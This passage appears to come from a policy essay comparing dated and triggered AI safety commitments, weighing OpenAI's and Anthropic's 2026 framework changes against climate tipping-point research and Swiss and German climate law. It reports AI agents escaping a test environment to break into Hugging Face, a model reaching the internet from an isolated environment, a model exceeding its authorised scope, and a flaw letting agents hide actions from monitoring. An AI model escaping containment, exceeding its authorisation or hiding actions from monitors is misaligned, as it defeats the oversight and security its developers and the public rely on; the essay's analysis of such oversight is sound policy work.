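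OpenAI also had time to prepare. It could have treated the High designation in February as an early-warning threshold and spent the next six months writing and publishing a Critical standard. On 18 August, it was still promising to revise its framework, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and it doesn't appear to have published the new version since. A legislator could prevent this delay by requiring a company to publish the standard for the next level as soon as one of its models reaches the level below.

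### Pauses after the incidents of July and September 2026

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, a model in training reached an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access.

The framework required little in response. If OpenAI had reasonable evidence that its safeguards were not working, it had to check the information and review whether the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI had not rated any model involved in the July incident as Critical, so a hold tied to that level would not have prevented the incident.

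OpenAI went further than its framework required. Immediately after the July incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided separately whether each kind of work could resume. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

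On 18 August OpenAI said it had slowed down because of both the July incident and the evidence about Astra. The dates suggest that the incident prompted the slowdown first. If the two-week pause was over by 18 August, as OpenAI's wording implies, it had started by 4 August, before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. The Astra finding then added to the delay, because all work with that model had to meet the strictest controls. In mid-August a significant number of Astra tasks were still on hold for this reason.

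The July incident also showed that OpenAI's monitoring had not covered every training run and test that involved tools. It had concentrated on frontier training and on models in use inside the company. The new system checks a model's internal activity while the model writes and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the system signals that a model has probably broken a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

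This rule is a small if-then commitment with a deadline, and it resolves the "cannot rule out" problem by requiring a stop. It also takes a lot of computing. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

In September the system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and the human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). On 25 September OpenAI announced that it had paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would not restart the affected training run and planned to replace it with a new one that had more alignment training. It also warned that it might need to pause again.

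IThome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), citing a later OpenAI post, reports that the stop lasted 11 days. This matches the time between the incident on 20 September and the resumption of training on 1 October. The report also describes a new control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

Quick detection limited the second incident, but the incident showed that OpenAI had resumed training in August with weaknesses still in place. The September escape came only 23 days after the company restarted its largest run. After July, OpenAI had cut many of its training systems' links to the internet but kept some for services such as logging and identity checks. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that when the company later set AI agents to attack these services, the agents found flaws in almost every one.

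OpenAI resumed training in October after fixing the flaws its agents had found and cutting off live internet access. It plans to keep that restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that OpenAI has not said what the better safeguards would be.

Outside checks are incomplete too. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

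A plan duty therefore needs a rule for incidents as well as for capability thresholds, and the incident rule should cover when work can resume. It could require a company to name the failure that led to the pause, show that the fix withstands a fresh attack, and have an independent reviewer confirm this. The review would take time, but OpenAI paused twice in one summer partly because its first round of fixes was incomplete.

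### Delays that no published threshold required

Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that in September OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had described the original Astra as its most aligned model only weeks earlier, so good results for one version did not guarantee good results for the next.

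For a model with High or Critical capabilities, the framework requires a report on safeguards against the model acting on its own in harmful ways. It sets no limit on how often a model may exceed its instructions before OpenAI has to hold it back, so it didn't dictate the outcome here. In November OpenAI explained that it holds back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Holding Astra back was a fresh judgement, made within a stricter review process that the company had introduced after July.

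Anthropic's delay to pre-training was even less connected to a published threshold, and Amodei denies that an incident prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him saying that the company mainly wanted time to improve alignment and the protection of its model weights.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead would lose nearly half its lead in a six-week delay. Mathur reports that Anthropic has also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and has found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues. That figure indicates a lot of work, but the remaining risk is hard to judge without knowing how severe the issues were or how many are still open.

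The delay is good evidence that a company can slow down voluntarily, even in a close race, but it does little to show that a written commitment can make a company do so. Amodei's condition for starting in January is that Anthropic is satisfied with its progress, and outsiders cannot test that. Anthropic's policy also did not clearly require the delay, because nine months earlier the company had removed its general promise to pause.

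### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic described its earlier policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. This commitment implied that the company would pause if it could not provide those safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy, released on 24 February 2026, removed that language.

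Anthropic did not lower its existing protections. It still commits to at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological weapons thresholds, whatever its competitors do. The changes mainly affected what it would do about more capable models.

| Subject | Before version 3 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing safeguards | An implied pause in development and deployment | No general promise to pause |
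| Protection of weights against states | A requirement for a future safety level | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Future capability levels | Safeguards named for two levels ahead, though never clearly defined for ASL-4 | Safeguards given only for the next level |
| Automated AI research | Two thresholds; at the lower one, Anthropic had to make a case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels | One threshold, equivalent to the old upper one; a "strong argument" on safety is recommended to the industry |
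| Areas of risk | Included radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber operations under assessment | Those areas removed; sabotage by AI models added |

Anthropic previously had to make its safety case once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The remaining research threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, is much harder to reach, so Anthropic gave up an earlier trigger as well as the obligation attached to it.

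Anthropic did not explain why it removed radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. Williams and Freund suggest the company may have come to think these risks are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The timing was unfortunate for cyber operations, because OpenAI's warning about Astra less than six months later concerned that capability.

In exchange, Anthropic added the roadmap and the regular Risk Reports. The reports cover some models it uses only internally and explain why the company decided to go ahead. Williams and Freund say that no other frontier developer does this in a structured way. If a report on a highly capable model is significantly redacted, an outside reviewer must also check whether the redactions materially change its conclusions. Anthropic can now say publicly that risk across the industry is too high while continuing to develop its own models.

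### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that the total danger depends on what every frontier developer does. If it pauses while others continue, it argues, less careful companies may take the lead, and Anthropic would lose the ability to do frontier safety research and influence what others do.

A simple model shows what has to be true for this argument to work. Suppose that Anthropic and each of *n* rivals create one unit of risk. If Anthropic continues, its research and example reduce each rival's risk by a share *k*. If it pauses, its own risk falls to zero, and the alarm this raises among governments and other companies reduces each rival's risk by a share *s*. Then:

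total risk if it continues = 1 + *n* × (1 − *k*)

total risk if it pauses = *n* × (1 − *s*)

Continuing is safer only if *k* − *s* is greater than 1 ÷ *n*. With four rivals, Anthropic's continued work would have to reduce each rival's risk by over 25 percentage points more than a pause would. If *k* is 30% and a pause has no effect on rivals, the total risk is 3.8 units if Anthropic continues and 4 if it pauses. If a pause would cut each rival's risk by 10%, the total risk with a pause falls to 3.6 units, and pausing becomes safer.

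The numbers are invented, but they show what the disagreement is about. Anthropic must believe that its presence at the frontier makes other companies much safer. This effect can be smaller for a company whose own models add less risk than its rivals' do. But a company usually needs this argument when it can't make its own model acceptably safe, and then the risk it adds may be large. Williams and Freund also think a pause would have been a credible warning that could have encouraged collective action, which is a reason to think *s* is above zero.

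Anthropic's other argument is that if declaring a threshold met leads to very expensive safeguards or a pause, a company has a reason not to declare it. The public may then get a false picture of the risk. This is most likely when test results are ambiguous, because the company can choose the convenient interpretation without lying.

The 2025 cases are consistent with this. Anthropic and OpenAI both had the required safeguards ready when they accepted that their models might have crossed a biology threshold. Astra is a partial exception, since OpenAI reported a possible Critical capability even though its framework called for a halt at that level. But OpenAI could continue much of the work, so the declaration disrupted its work less than a full halt would have.

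Instead of removing the pause, a law could deal with the incentive by letting an independent evaluator decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, or by applying the pause unless the company can rule the capability out. A legislator could impose either arrangement on Anthropic's competitors, which Anthropic could not easily do itself.

### The charge of a broken promise

Some critics say Anthropic employees repeatedly assured them that the policy bound the company, and that people made career decisions because they believed this. They expected Anthropic to adjust its thresholds and safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the policy's central promise. They also object that a company hasn't committed itself to anything if it can rewrite the commitment whenever the condition is about to be met.

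Defenders reply that Anthropic always presented the policy as a first attempt, and that new methods of managing risk often change fundamentally. They say voluntary commitments were supposed to lead to regulation that would bind everyone, but that political support for this was weaker than they had hoped. They also complain that critics have given few specific examples of who promised what.

A footnote in the old policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in some circumstances. The 2023 version required an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic later broadened the clause so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer were to "pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. It also promised to invest significantly in persuading the US government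 to regulate the risk.

So the pause had always been conditional in principle. Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, had also recommended escape clauses for early voluntary commitments in his 2024 primer. But he too describes the move away from an implied unilateral pause as the biggest change in that version. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic gave the impression that its commitment was binding and failed to correct that impression.

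The criticism seems fair as a complaint about trust, even though the footnote weakens the claim that Anthropic had made an absolute promise. Anthropic also dropped the pause without using the exit it had written. Using the exit would have required the company to point to a particular competitor and make its case to the government, whereas it could amend the policy just by publishing a new version. In a legal duty, an amendment that removes a hold should have to meet at least the same conditions as an exemption from it.

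Williams and Freund viewed the rewrite negatively at first, but more favourably as they studied it. They think that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Admitting to such risks in a Risk Report would attract less attention than breaking a promise to pause. They worry less about this than some critics do because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

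They compare three choices open to the company. It could keep the promise and fall behind when it had to pause. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would encourage it to argue that its model added little to the existing danger. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and publish more about the risks. They prefer the last option. But version 3 does not fully remove the incentive to make that argument, because Anthropic may still justify a decision partly by comparing its risk with that of competitors.

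Williams and Freund also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as board approval before it deploys any model above a certain capability level. They argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. When they wrote, its efforts seemed to fall short of what its own reasoning implied. Amodei called for legislation in essays later that year, which partly addresses that criticism.

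They feared that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. OpenAI's pauses later in 2026 are some evidence against this, but they don't show whether the company will weaken its commitments. Its revised framework will be a better test.

### Commitments that depend on competitors

Under its old policy, Anthropic started from a high level of protection and could reduce it if competitors did less. It now starts from a lower level and promises more only if other developers adopt strong protections or Anthropic has a clear lead. When nobody knows what competitors are doing, the weaker safeguards therefore apply, instead of the stronger ones that the old policy would have kept in place.

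The November delay shows how little the new conditions may require. Anthropic promises to delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its model, but it would seldom have that evidence in a race as close as the one Amodei describes.

Version 3 also promises that if Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguards are more effective, it will make a significant effort to match them, provided it can do so at a similar cost. Williams and Freund welcome this promise because it could lead companies to copy the best protections. It will work better for measures that companies publish than for security, where a careful competitor has good reason to keep the details secret.

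OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. The change must not meaningfully increase overall risk. OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

These conditions are better than an unlimited exception, but they still allow a large drop in protection. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 60%. OpenAI could reduce its figure to 61% and remain more protective than the rival. The share of dangerous requests that get through would rise from 5% to 39%, almost eight times as many. OpenAI could argue that attackers would use the rival's model anyway, so overall risk would hardly change. That argument is reasonable if the two models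 are equally capable and equally easy to obtain. If OpenAI's is more capable, the rival's weak filters don't justify the drop, because attackers can get help from OpenAI's model that they can't get elsewhere.

The companies' concern about competition is still serious. OpenAI has said that its September pause weakened its competitive position, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, and it now wants common standards so that developers who put safety first don't lose out. Its pauses were too short, however, to show what a company would do if a safeguard took a year to build. For the hold to survive a longer delay, a legislator would have to apply it to all frontier developers within the law's reach and let a regulator, not the company, decide when a competitor's conduct justifies an exception.

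## Deciding which form suits a risk that is uncertain and may arrive suddenly

A developer could lose its lead during a year-long hold, so a legislator needs to know when a date alone would protect the public. That depends on four features of the risk: whether the size of the harm is uncertain, whether its timing is uncertain, whether it could arrive suddenly, with little time between the first sign and the damage, and whether it could be irreversible. A risk can have some of these features without the others. A river flood is sudden, but people can usually rebuild, whereas a species may take decades to die out and never return.

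### Unknown size

If nobody knows how much harm a risk could do, the number in a dated target is hard to defend. People who expect severe warming will want faster emissions cuts than people who expect mild warming. A trigger ties the response to the evidence, so they don't have to settle that disagreement first.

The economist Ross McKitrick designed a carbon tax on this principle. In *A simple state-contingent pricing rule for complex intertemporal externalities*, McKitrick (2011) objects that economic models can calculate an ideal path of charges for decades ahead only by assuming away many of the main uncertainties. He would instead start with a tax of about $10 per tonne of CO2 and let it rise or fall with the temperature of the tropical atmosphere below about 16 km. According to climate models, this region should show the strongest and fastest warming if CO2 is the cause.

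McKitrick explains in *An Evidence-Based Approach to Pricing CO2 Emissions* that people who fear rapid warming would expect the tax to climb, while sceptics would expect it to stay low, so both might accept the same rule. Karnofsky offers much the same bargain to people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous. McKitrick and Lee's *Forming a Majority Coalition for Carbon Taxes under a State-Contingent Updating Rule* (2017) presents a voting model in which the rule wins a majority however far apart voters' beliefs are, whereas wider disagreement weakens support for a fixed policy.

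McKitrick is a prominent dissenter from mainstream climate policy, and his tax's low starting rate fits that view. The energy blog MasterResource points out that the tax has to start low in case the sceptics are right, and must then jump if temperatures rise. By then, the CO2 that companies emitted under the low tax is already in the air. A charge tied to observed conditions therefore suits a harm of unknown size, provided those conditions change early enough for people to respond.

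### Unknown timing

A company that sets a date for a safeguard risks the danger coming first. Climate scientists disagree about whether anyone can forecast when a system such as an ice sheet or an ocean current will reach a tipping point and shift into a different state. Reversing the shift can take a larger change in conditions than the one that caused it.

Much of the argument concerns the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north. As a stable system approaches some kinds of tipping point, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its fluctuations become larger and last longer. Researchers can measure this slowdown and extrapolate to when the system would stop recovering. Using this method, *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* predicts a collapse as soon as mid-century, with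 a 95% confidence range of 2037 to 2109. The range assumes that the model is approximately correct.

Ben Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024) argue in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components* that such extrapolation can't give a usable date, even if the system is approaching a tipping point. One reason is that the coverage of observations has changed over time, and researchers have to fill the gaps in the historical record.

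The same measurement can also give very different tipping dates, depending on the model. *Predicting tipping points* (Lohmann, 2026) describes two ways in which simple models of the Atlantic circulation can tip. In one, the speed of recovery is proportional to the square root of the remaining distance to the tipping point, and in the other it is proportional to the distance itself. Suppose that conditions have worsened steadily for 50 years and the speed of recovery has halved. On the straight-line model, the system is halfway to the tipping point and has 50 years left. On the square-root model, only a quarter of the distance remains (because the square root of ¼ is ½), and the system will cover it in about 17 years.

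Lohmann adds that scientists can't check their methods against earlier cases of human-caused climate tipping, as they can with forecasts of earthquakes or market crashes. That seems a good reason to distrust a narrow range of dates. A planner who has only a wide range can still plan for its early end, but the protection may then be ready decades before anyone needs it.

A trigger does not require a forecast of when the risk will arrive. AI developers can also test each model repeatedly, whereas nobody can run trials on the Atlantic. But a trigger offers no protection until someone notices that its condition has been met.

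### Sudden onset

An abrupt climate change can still take decades. *Opportunities for Earth Observation to Inform Risk Management for Ocean Tipping Points* cites a survey's estimate that the Atlantic circulation would take 15 to 300 years to collapse after passing its threshold. Some past changes were faster. The Younger Dryas, a cold period near the end of the last ice age, ended in about ten years. The system can pass the threshold well before anyone sees the full damage, so a rule triggered by visible damage comes too late.

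An AI developer may learn in a single week that a finished model can do something its predecessor could not. If the jump is too large for an early-warning threshold to give enough notice, only a hold or an existing safeguard will protect the public.

The speed of change can also move the threshold. Lohmann explains that a system which lags behind changing conditions may tip before those conditions reach the level that would tip it under slow change. Similarly, a company's security staff who can keep up with a tenfold rise in capability over three years might fail if the same rise takes one year, so a threshold that was safe in slower years may later be too high.

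### Irreversibility

When harm would be permanent, a company should be willing to stop on suspicion, because it can resume if the suspicion turns out to be wrong.

Lemoine and Traeger studied how tipping points, which shift the climate permanently, should affect climate policy. In their model, a policymaker doesn't know where a threshold lies but learns about it by watching how the climate responds. *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (2012) reports that allowing for tipping points raises the best near-term carbon tax by up to 45% and lowers peak warming by up to 0.5°C. The published version, *Watch Your Step* (2014), reports that the effect on the tax grows over time.

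Avoiding disaster so far does not mean the next step is safe, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a climate threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1.5°C and 4.5°C of warming. The chance of crossing it in the first half degree is 0.5 ÷ 3, or 17%. If warming reaches 2.5°C without crossing it, only 2°C of the range is left, and the chance for the next half degree rises to 25%. Even this assumes that people would notice promptly if warming had crossed the threshold. Likewise, a developer that has released five models without a disaster has learned about those five, but little about a sixth that is much more capable.

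Not knowing the odds doesn't automatically justify more caution. Lemoine and Traeger find that a policymaker's dislike of unknown odds can strengthen or weaken the effect of tipping points on policy, although in their simulations it raises the carbon tax.

de Zeeuw and van der Ploeg, in *Climate Tipping and Economic Growth*, reach a conclusion closer to a plan duty. They recommend building up extra capital before a shock and taxing emissions in proportion to the added chance of a catastrophe. The two measures partly replace each other, because a tax that makes the shock less likely reduces the need for savings. A plan can likewise prepare for a dangerous capability by a date and also restrict the approach to it, and doing more of one reduces how much it needs of the other.

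### Groups that had to avoid a shared loss

The models of Lemoine and Traeger assume a single policymaker who does what is best overall. In practice there are many emitters and several frontier developers, and each may hope the others will bear the cost of safety. Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, argues that a known threshold can solve this problem. If the threshold is clearly worth avoiding, each country has a reason to do its share, because its own shortfall would trigger a catastrophe that harms it too.

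*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment with 400 students in Magdeburg, who played in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged personal contributions, but neither was binding.

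When the threshold was known to be 150 chips, eight of the ten groups avoided the loss. The other two failed because one member of each gave much less than they had pledged. When the threshold was known but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided the loss. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, nine groups were certain to incur the loss and the tenth had a 7% chance of avoiding it. When both the threshold and the loss were uncertain, three groups had some chance of avoiding the loss, at most 20%.

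The collapse follows from the payoffs. With a known threshold of 150, suppose the other nine students have bought 135 chips. The tenth can buy the missing 15 for €6 (ten cheap and five expensive), get €0.75 back and avoid losing €15. Buying would still make sense if the loss were only €10, which is why uncertainty about its size did no damage. With a threshold between 100 and 200, one more chip improves the group's chances by at most one percentage point, worth €0.15 to the buyer. With the usual €0.05 added, a student who pays €1 for an expensive chip gets back only €0.20, even though the group as a whole gets €2.

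The same reasoning predicts how narrow the range must be before self-interest is enough. An expensive chip pays for itself if:

€15 ÷ width of the range + €0.05 ≥ €1

The width can therefore be at most 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8 chips. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction with 500 students and the same rules.

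| Possible threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Other groups | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | Two failed | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | Six had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | All failed | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | All failed | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None | One had a 7% chance | 18% |

Behaviour changed sharply between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20, as the formula predicts. The results for the known threshold and the widest range match the 2012 results so closely that the two papers may share some sessions. The papers therefore shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

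A later experiment let groups change course. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) gave 240 people $40 each and had them play ten rounds in groups of six. Groups that paid too little into a common fund lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

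| What the group knew | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|
| Threshold of $120 throughout | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84–$156 | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108–$132 | 61% |

The narrow warning significantly raised payments in the second half of the game. But with ten groups per condition, the difference between 61% and 42% could easily be chance. Only two of the ten groups that received this warning paid the $132 that would have made them safe, although that was only $2 more per member than an equal share of $120. A good early warning may lead people to aim for the most likely threshold when they should leave a margin.

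Hurlstone and colleagues also describe an experiment by Milinski and others in which groups that knew the final threshold had to reach an intermediate one by the middle of the game. This requirement modestly improved their chances of reaching the final threshold. The result gives some support to interim targets, but only where the final threshold is known.

### How far the students resemble companies

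The students played for small sums, had equal resources and knew the exact odds. Companies differ in size, answer to shareholders and often gain a great deal by carrying on, and nobody can tell them the odds of reaching a dangerous threshold. The limit of 15.8 chips, or a warning within 10%, is therefore no guide to how precise an AI test must be.

In the Magdeburg game, one student could also make up for another by buying more chips. Emissions work somewhat like this because cuts by different companies add up. AI security often works differently, because if one developer lets thieves copy a dangerous model, strong protection at nine others won't repair the damage. The game's results may therefore be too optimistic when applied to AI.

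The incentive should still carry over to companies, since one that doubts whether its own effort will be decisive has less reason to pay for it, whatever it has pledged. This applies to voluntary effort, but a law can change the calculation. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer partly by restricting trade in certain chemicals with countries outside the treaty. In their game, a fine of more than €0.95 for each missing chip would make every chip worth buying, whatever the other players did.

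A regulator can set an exact legal threshold even when the natural one is uncertain, but it has to choose a level that leaves a margin. In the game with a range of 100 to 200, it would require 200 chips, not 150. Companies would know what they had to do, though some would complain, perhaps correctly, that less would have been enough.

### An illustrative model of dates and triggers

Suppose that a dangerous capability will arrive after one, two or four years, with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼. It arrives without useful warning, and its safeguard takes a year to build. Three quantities matter:

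- exposure, the time during which a company has the dangerous model with neither a safeguard nor a hold;
- the length of any hold;
- idle time, during which a finished safeguard waits for the capability.

Under a dated plan with no hold, the company starts work after one year and finishes after two. If the capability arrives after one year, the company is exposed for a year, so the expected exposure is ¼ × 1 = 0.25 years. If the capability arrives after four years, the safeguard has been idle for two years, so the expected idle time is ¼ × 2 = 0.5 years.

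A trigger that starts the work and imposes a hold prevents all exposure, but the company has to stop for a year no matter when the capability arrives. If the company follows the dated plan and also accepts the hold, it stops only if the capability arrives after one year.

| Plan | Expected exposure (years) | Expected hold (years) | Expected idle time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date only, no hold | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
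| Trigger that starts work, no hold | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trigger that starts work, with hold | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Date and trigger, with hold | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Adding a hold to the dated plan replaces 0.25 years of exposure with 0.25 years of hold. This is worthwhile whenever a year of exposure is worse than a year of hold, as it surely would be for a catastrophic risk. Adding a date to the trigger saves 0.75 years of hold but adds 0.5 years of idle time, which is worthwhile unless an idle year is more than 1.5 times as bad as a year of hold.

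An idle safeguard uses staff time and computing, but a year's hold would probably set a frontier developer back far more, because developers' leads over one another are small. On these assumptions, the combined plan looks better for both the company and the public.

The best date depends on the same costs. With the hold in place, changing the date never creates exposure, and only the balance between holding and idling changes:

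| Safeguard due after | Expected hold (years) | Expected idle time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0 | 1.25 |
| 2 years | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 4 years | 0.75 | 0 |

Two years is the best of these dates if a year's hold costs between one and three times as much as an idle year. If a hold costs more than that, the company should start at once and finish after one year. A developer in a close race should therefore choose an early date out of self-interest, if it expects the hold to bind.

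### When a test misses the capability

Suppose tests miss the capability 30% of the time. Under the combined plan, a miss matters only if the capability arrives after one year, because the safeguard is ready in the other cases. The company is then exposed for up to a year, until the safeguard is finished, so the expected exposure is at most ¼ × 0.3 × 1 = 0.075 years.

With only a trigger, a test that misses the capability leaves the company exposed until somebody discovers it. If that takes a year, the expected exposure is 0.3 years, four times the 0.075 years under the combined plan. If it takes two years, the expected exposure rises to 0.6 years, but under the combined plan it stays at 0.075 because the date limits how long exposure from a testing mistake can last.

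That protection depends on the company switching the safeguard on by the date. If the company builds a filter but waits for a positive test before using it, the filter gives no protection when the test misses the danger. Running a filter early costs more than keeping it in reserve, but some of the money spent before the filter is needed insures against a faulty test.

### What could reverse the result

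Some safeguards can't be specified in advance. In his primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky warns that researchers don't yet know how to make models reliably refuse harmful requests without also refusing nearly everything else, and may not find out within any particular period. For such a safeguard, the model's one-year lead time is only a guess.

Other safeguards might be ready on time but turn out to be wrong for the capability that arrives. Let *u* be the probability of this. If the company then needs a full year to build a suitable one:

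expected hold under the combined plan = 0.25 + 0.75 × *u* years

With *u* at 50%, the expected hold rises from 0.25 to 0.625 years. At 100%, the date saves no time, and the company has also paid for a useless safeguard. The outcome is worse if nobody notices that the safeguard is unsuitable, because the company then carries on and is exposed to the risk during the time it would have spent on hold. Dates work best for measures that help against many dangers, such as monitoring and security for model weights, while a filter against one kind of misuse may have to wait until developers understand the capability better.

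The model also assumes that the company obeys the hold. If the probability that it does not is *v*, the trigger alone leaves *v* years of expected exposure, the combined plan leaves 0.25 × *v* years, and the dated plan without a hold leaves 0.25 years. The dated plan therefore protects the public better than the trigger alone if *v* is above 25%. The short pauses of 2026 give little evidence of how large *v* would be for a year-long hold.

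A legal date is unnecessary if the hold is certain and the tests are reliable. A company that expects to lose a year if it is unprepared has its own reason to finish early, and it knows better than a legislator how long the work will take. The reason to set a legal date is doubt about both conditions, and legislators should insist on dates most where regulators have the least power to enforce a hold.

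A wrong forecast can do harm whether it is too early or too late. If the capability is certain to arrive after one year, the dated plan without a hold leaves a full year of exposure. Under the combined plan, the company instead holds for a year, as it would with the trigger alone. Setting the date saves no time in this case, but it leaves the company no worse off.

If the forecast is too early, the costs build up less noticeably. Suppose the latest possible arrival is after ten years instead of four. Expected idle time rises to ¼ × 8 = 2 years, and the combined plan is better than the trigger alone only if an idle year costs less than 37.5% as much as a year's hold. If the capability never arrives, the company could maintain a useless safeguard indefinitely. A plan duty should therefore let a company scale back a safeguard when the evidence changes, as long as it can restore full protection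 before the capability could arrive.

### Climate thresholds and gradual harm from AI

Climate risk also has thresholds, but a hold at the threshold would be a poor response. Stopping new emissions would not remove the CO2 already in the air, and the system might already have tipped without anyone noticing. Barrett and Dannenberg add that early-warning signals arrive late, when few options may remain besides adapting or deliberately altering the climate. The better response is a dated pathway with a margin for error and a rule that steepens the cuts if signs of instability appear. Such a rule would resemble McKitrick's tax, except that it would start from a cautious level.

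Some harm from AI builds up gradually, without any model crossing a clear threshold. Fraud is a plausible example, because each convincing message does a little damage and a modest improvement in many widely used models could do more total harm than one striking advance. For such harm, a capability trigger might never take effect, or might have taken effect years ago without changing the trend.

A dated target suits this kind of harm better if the company can count something it largely controls. For instance, it could promise that within a year it will halve the share of known scam requests that get past its filters, and report the result every quarter. As with an intensity target for emissions, it should also report the absolute number, in case the volume of requests grows.

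## Rules and proposals that already join dates to triggers

Climate policy already combines dates with triggers. In Switzerland, a missed emissions target raises a tax, and in Germany, the government must act if a forecast shows that a target will be missed. On the Thames, planners must decide on new flood defences by a date that moves with the measured sea level. The first laws and codes for frontier AI combine dates and triggers more loosely, and in November 2026 OpenAI and the chief executive of Anthropic each proposed stronger versions.

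### Switzerland's automatic levy

Since 2008 Switzerland has charged a levy on the CO2 from heating fuels such as oil and natural gas. The government set dated emissions targets for these fuels and fixed in advance how far the levy would rise if the country missed them.

| From 1 January | Levy per tonne of CO2 | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 12 francs | First rate |
| 2010 | 36 francs | 2008 emissions above target |
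| 2014 | 60 francs | 2012 emissions above 79% of the 1990 level |
| 2016 | 84 francs | 2014 emissions above 78% |
| 2018 | 96 francs | 2016 emissions above 73% |
| 2022 | 120 francs | 2020 emissions above 67% |

The size of some levy increases depended on how far emissions exceeded the target. For 2016, the CO2 Ordinance provided for a levy of 72 francs if emissions exceeded 76% of the 1990 level and 84 francs if they exceeded 78%. For 2018, it provided for 96 francs above 73% and 120 francs above 76%. Emissions were between those two limits, so the levy rose to 96 francs.

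Each increase in the levy followed from a published emissions figure, without a new political decision. A company whose boilers emit 10,000 tonnes a year could work out that its bill would rise from 960,000 francs to 1.2 million if the country missed its 2020 target. Some companies can avoid the levy by committing to cut their own emissions, which gives them a reason to make a plan and keep to it.

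The Swiss levy responds slowly. Emissions in 2020 did not change the rate until 2022. The rate also cannot rise further, because it has reached the legal cap of 120 francs, and in June 2021 voters rejected a revised act that would have allowed up to 210. A drafter who copies this design should say what happens after the last increase.

For AI, a two-year lag would be far too long, but the automatic consequence is worth copying. A developer that misses a safeguard deadline could, for example, lose permission the next day to use its most capable models for certain internal work. Nobody would then have to decide, under commercial pressure, whether the miss was serious enough to act on.

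### Germany's change of trigger

Germany's Climate Protection Act of 2019 set a yearly emissions limit for each sector, such as transport or buildings. If a sector exceeded its limit, the responsible ministry had three months to present an immediate programme to bring the sector back within its limits. An independent council of experts checked the figures and the programme.

This trigger acted quickly and made clear who had to respond, but it could not guarantee a good response. The transport sector exceeded its emissions limit in 2021, 2022 and 2023. The transport ministry's 2022 programme was so weak that the council declined to examine it in detail. In November 2023 a Berlin court ruled that the government had to adopt immediate programmes for transport and buildings.

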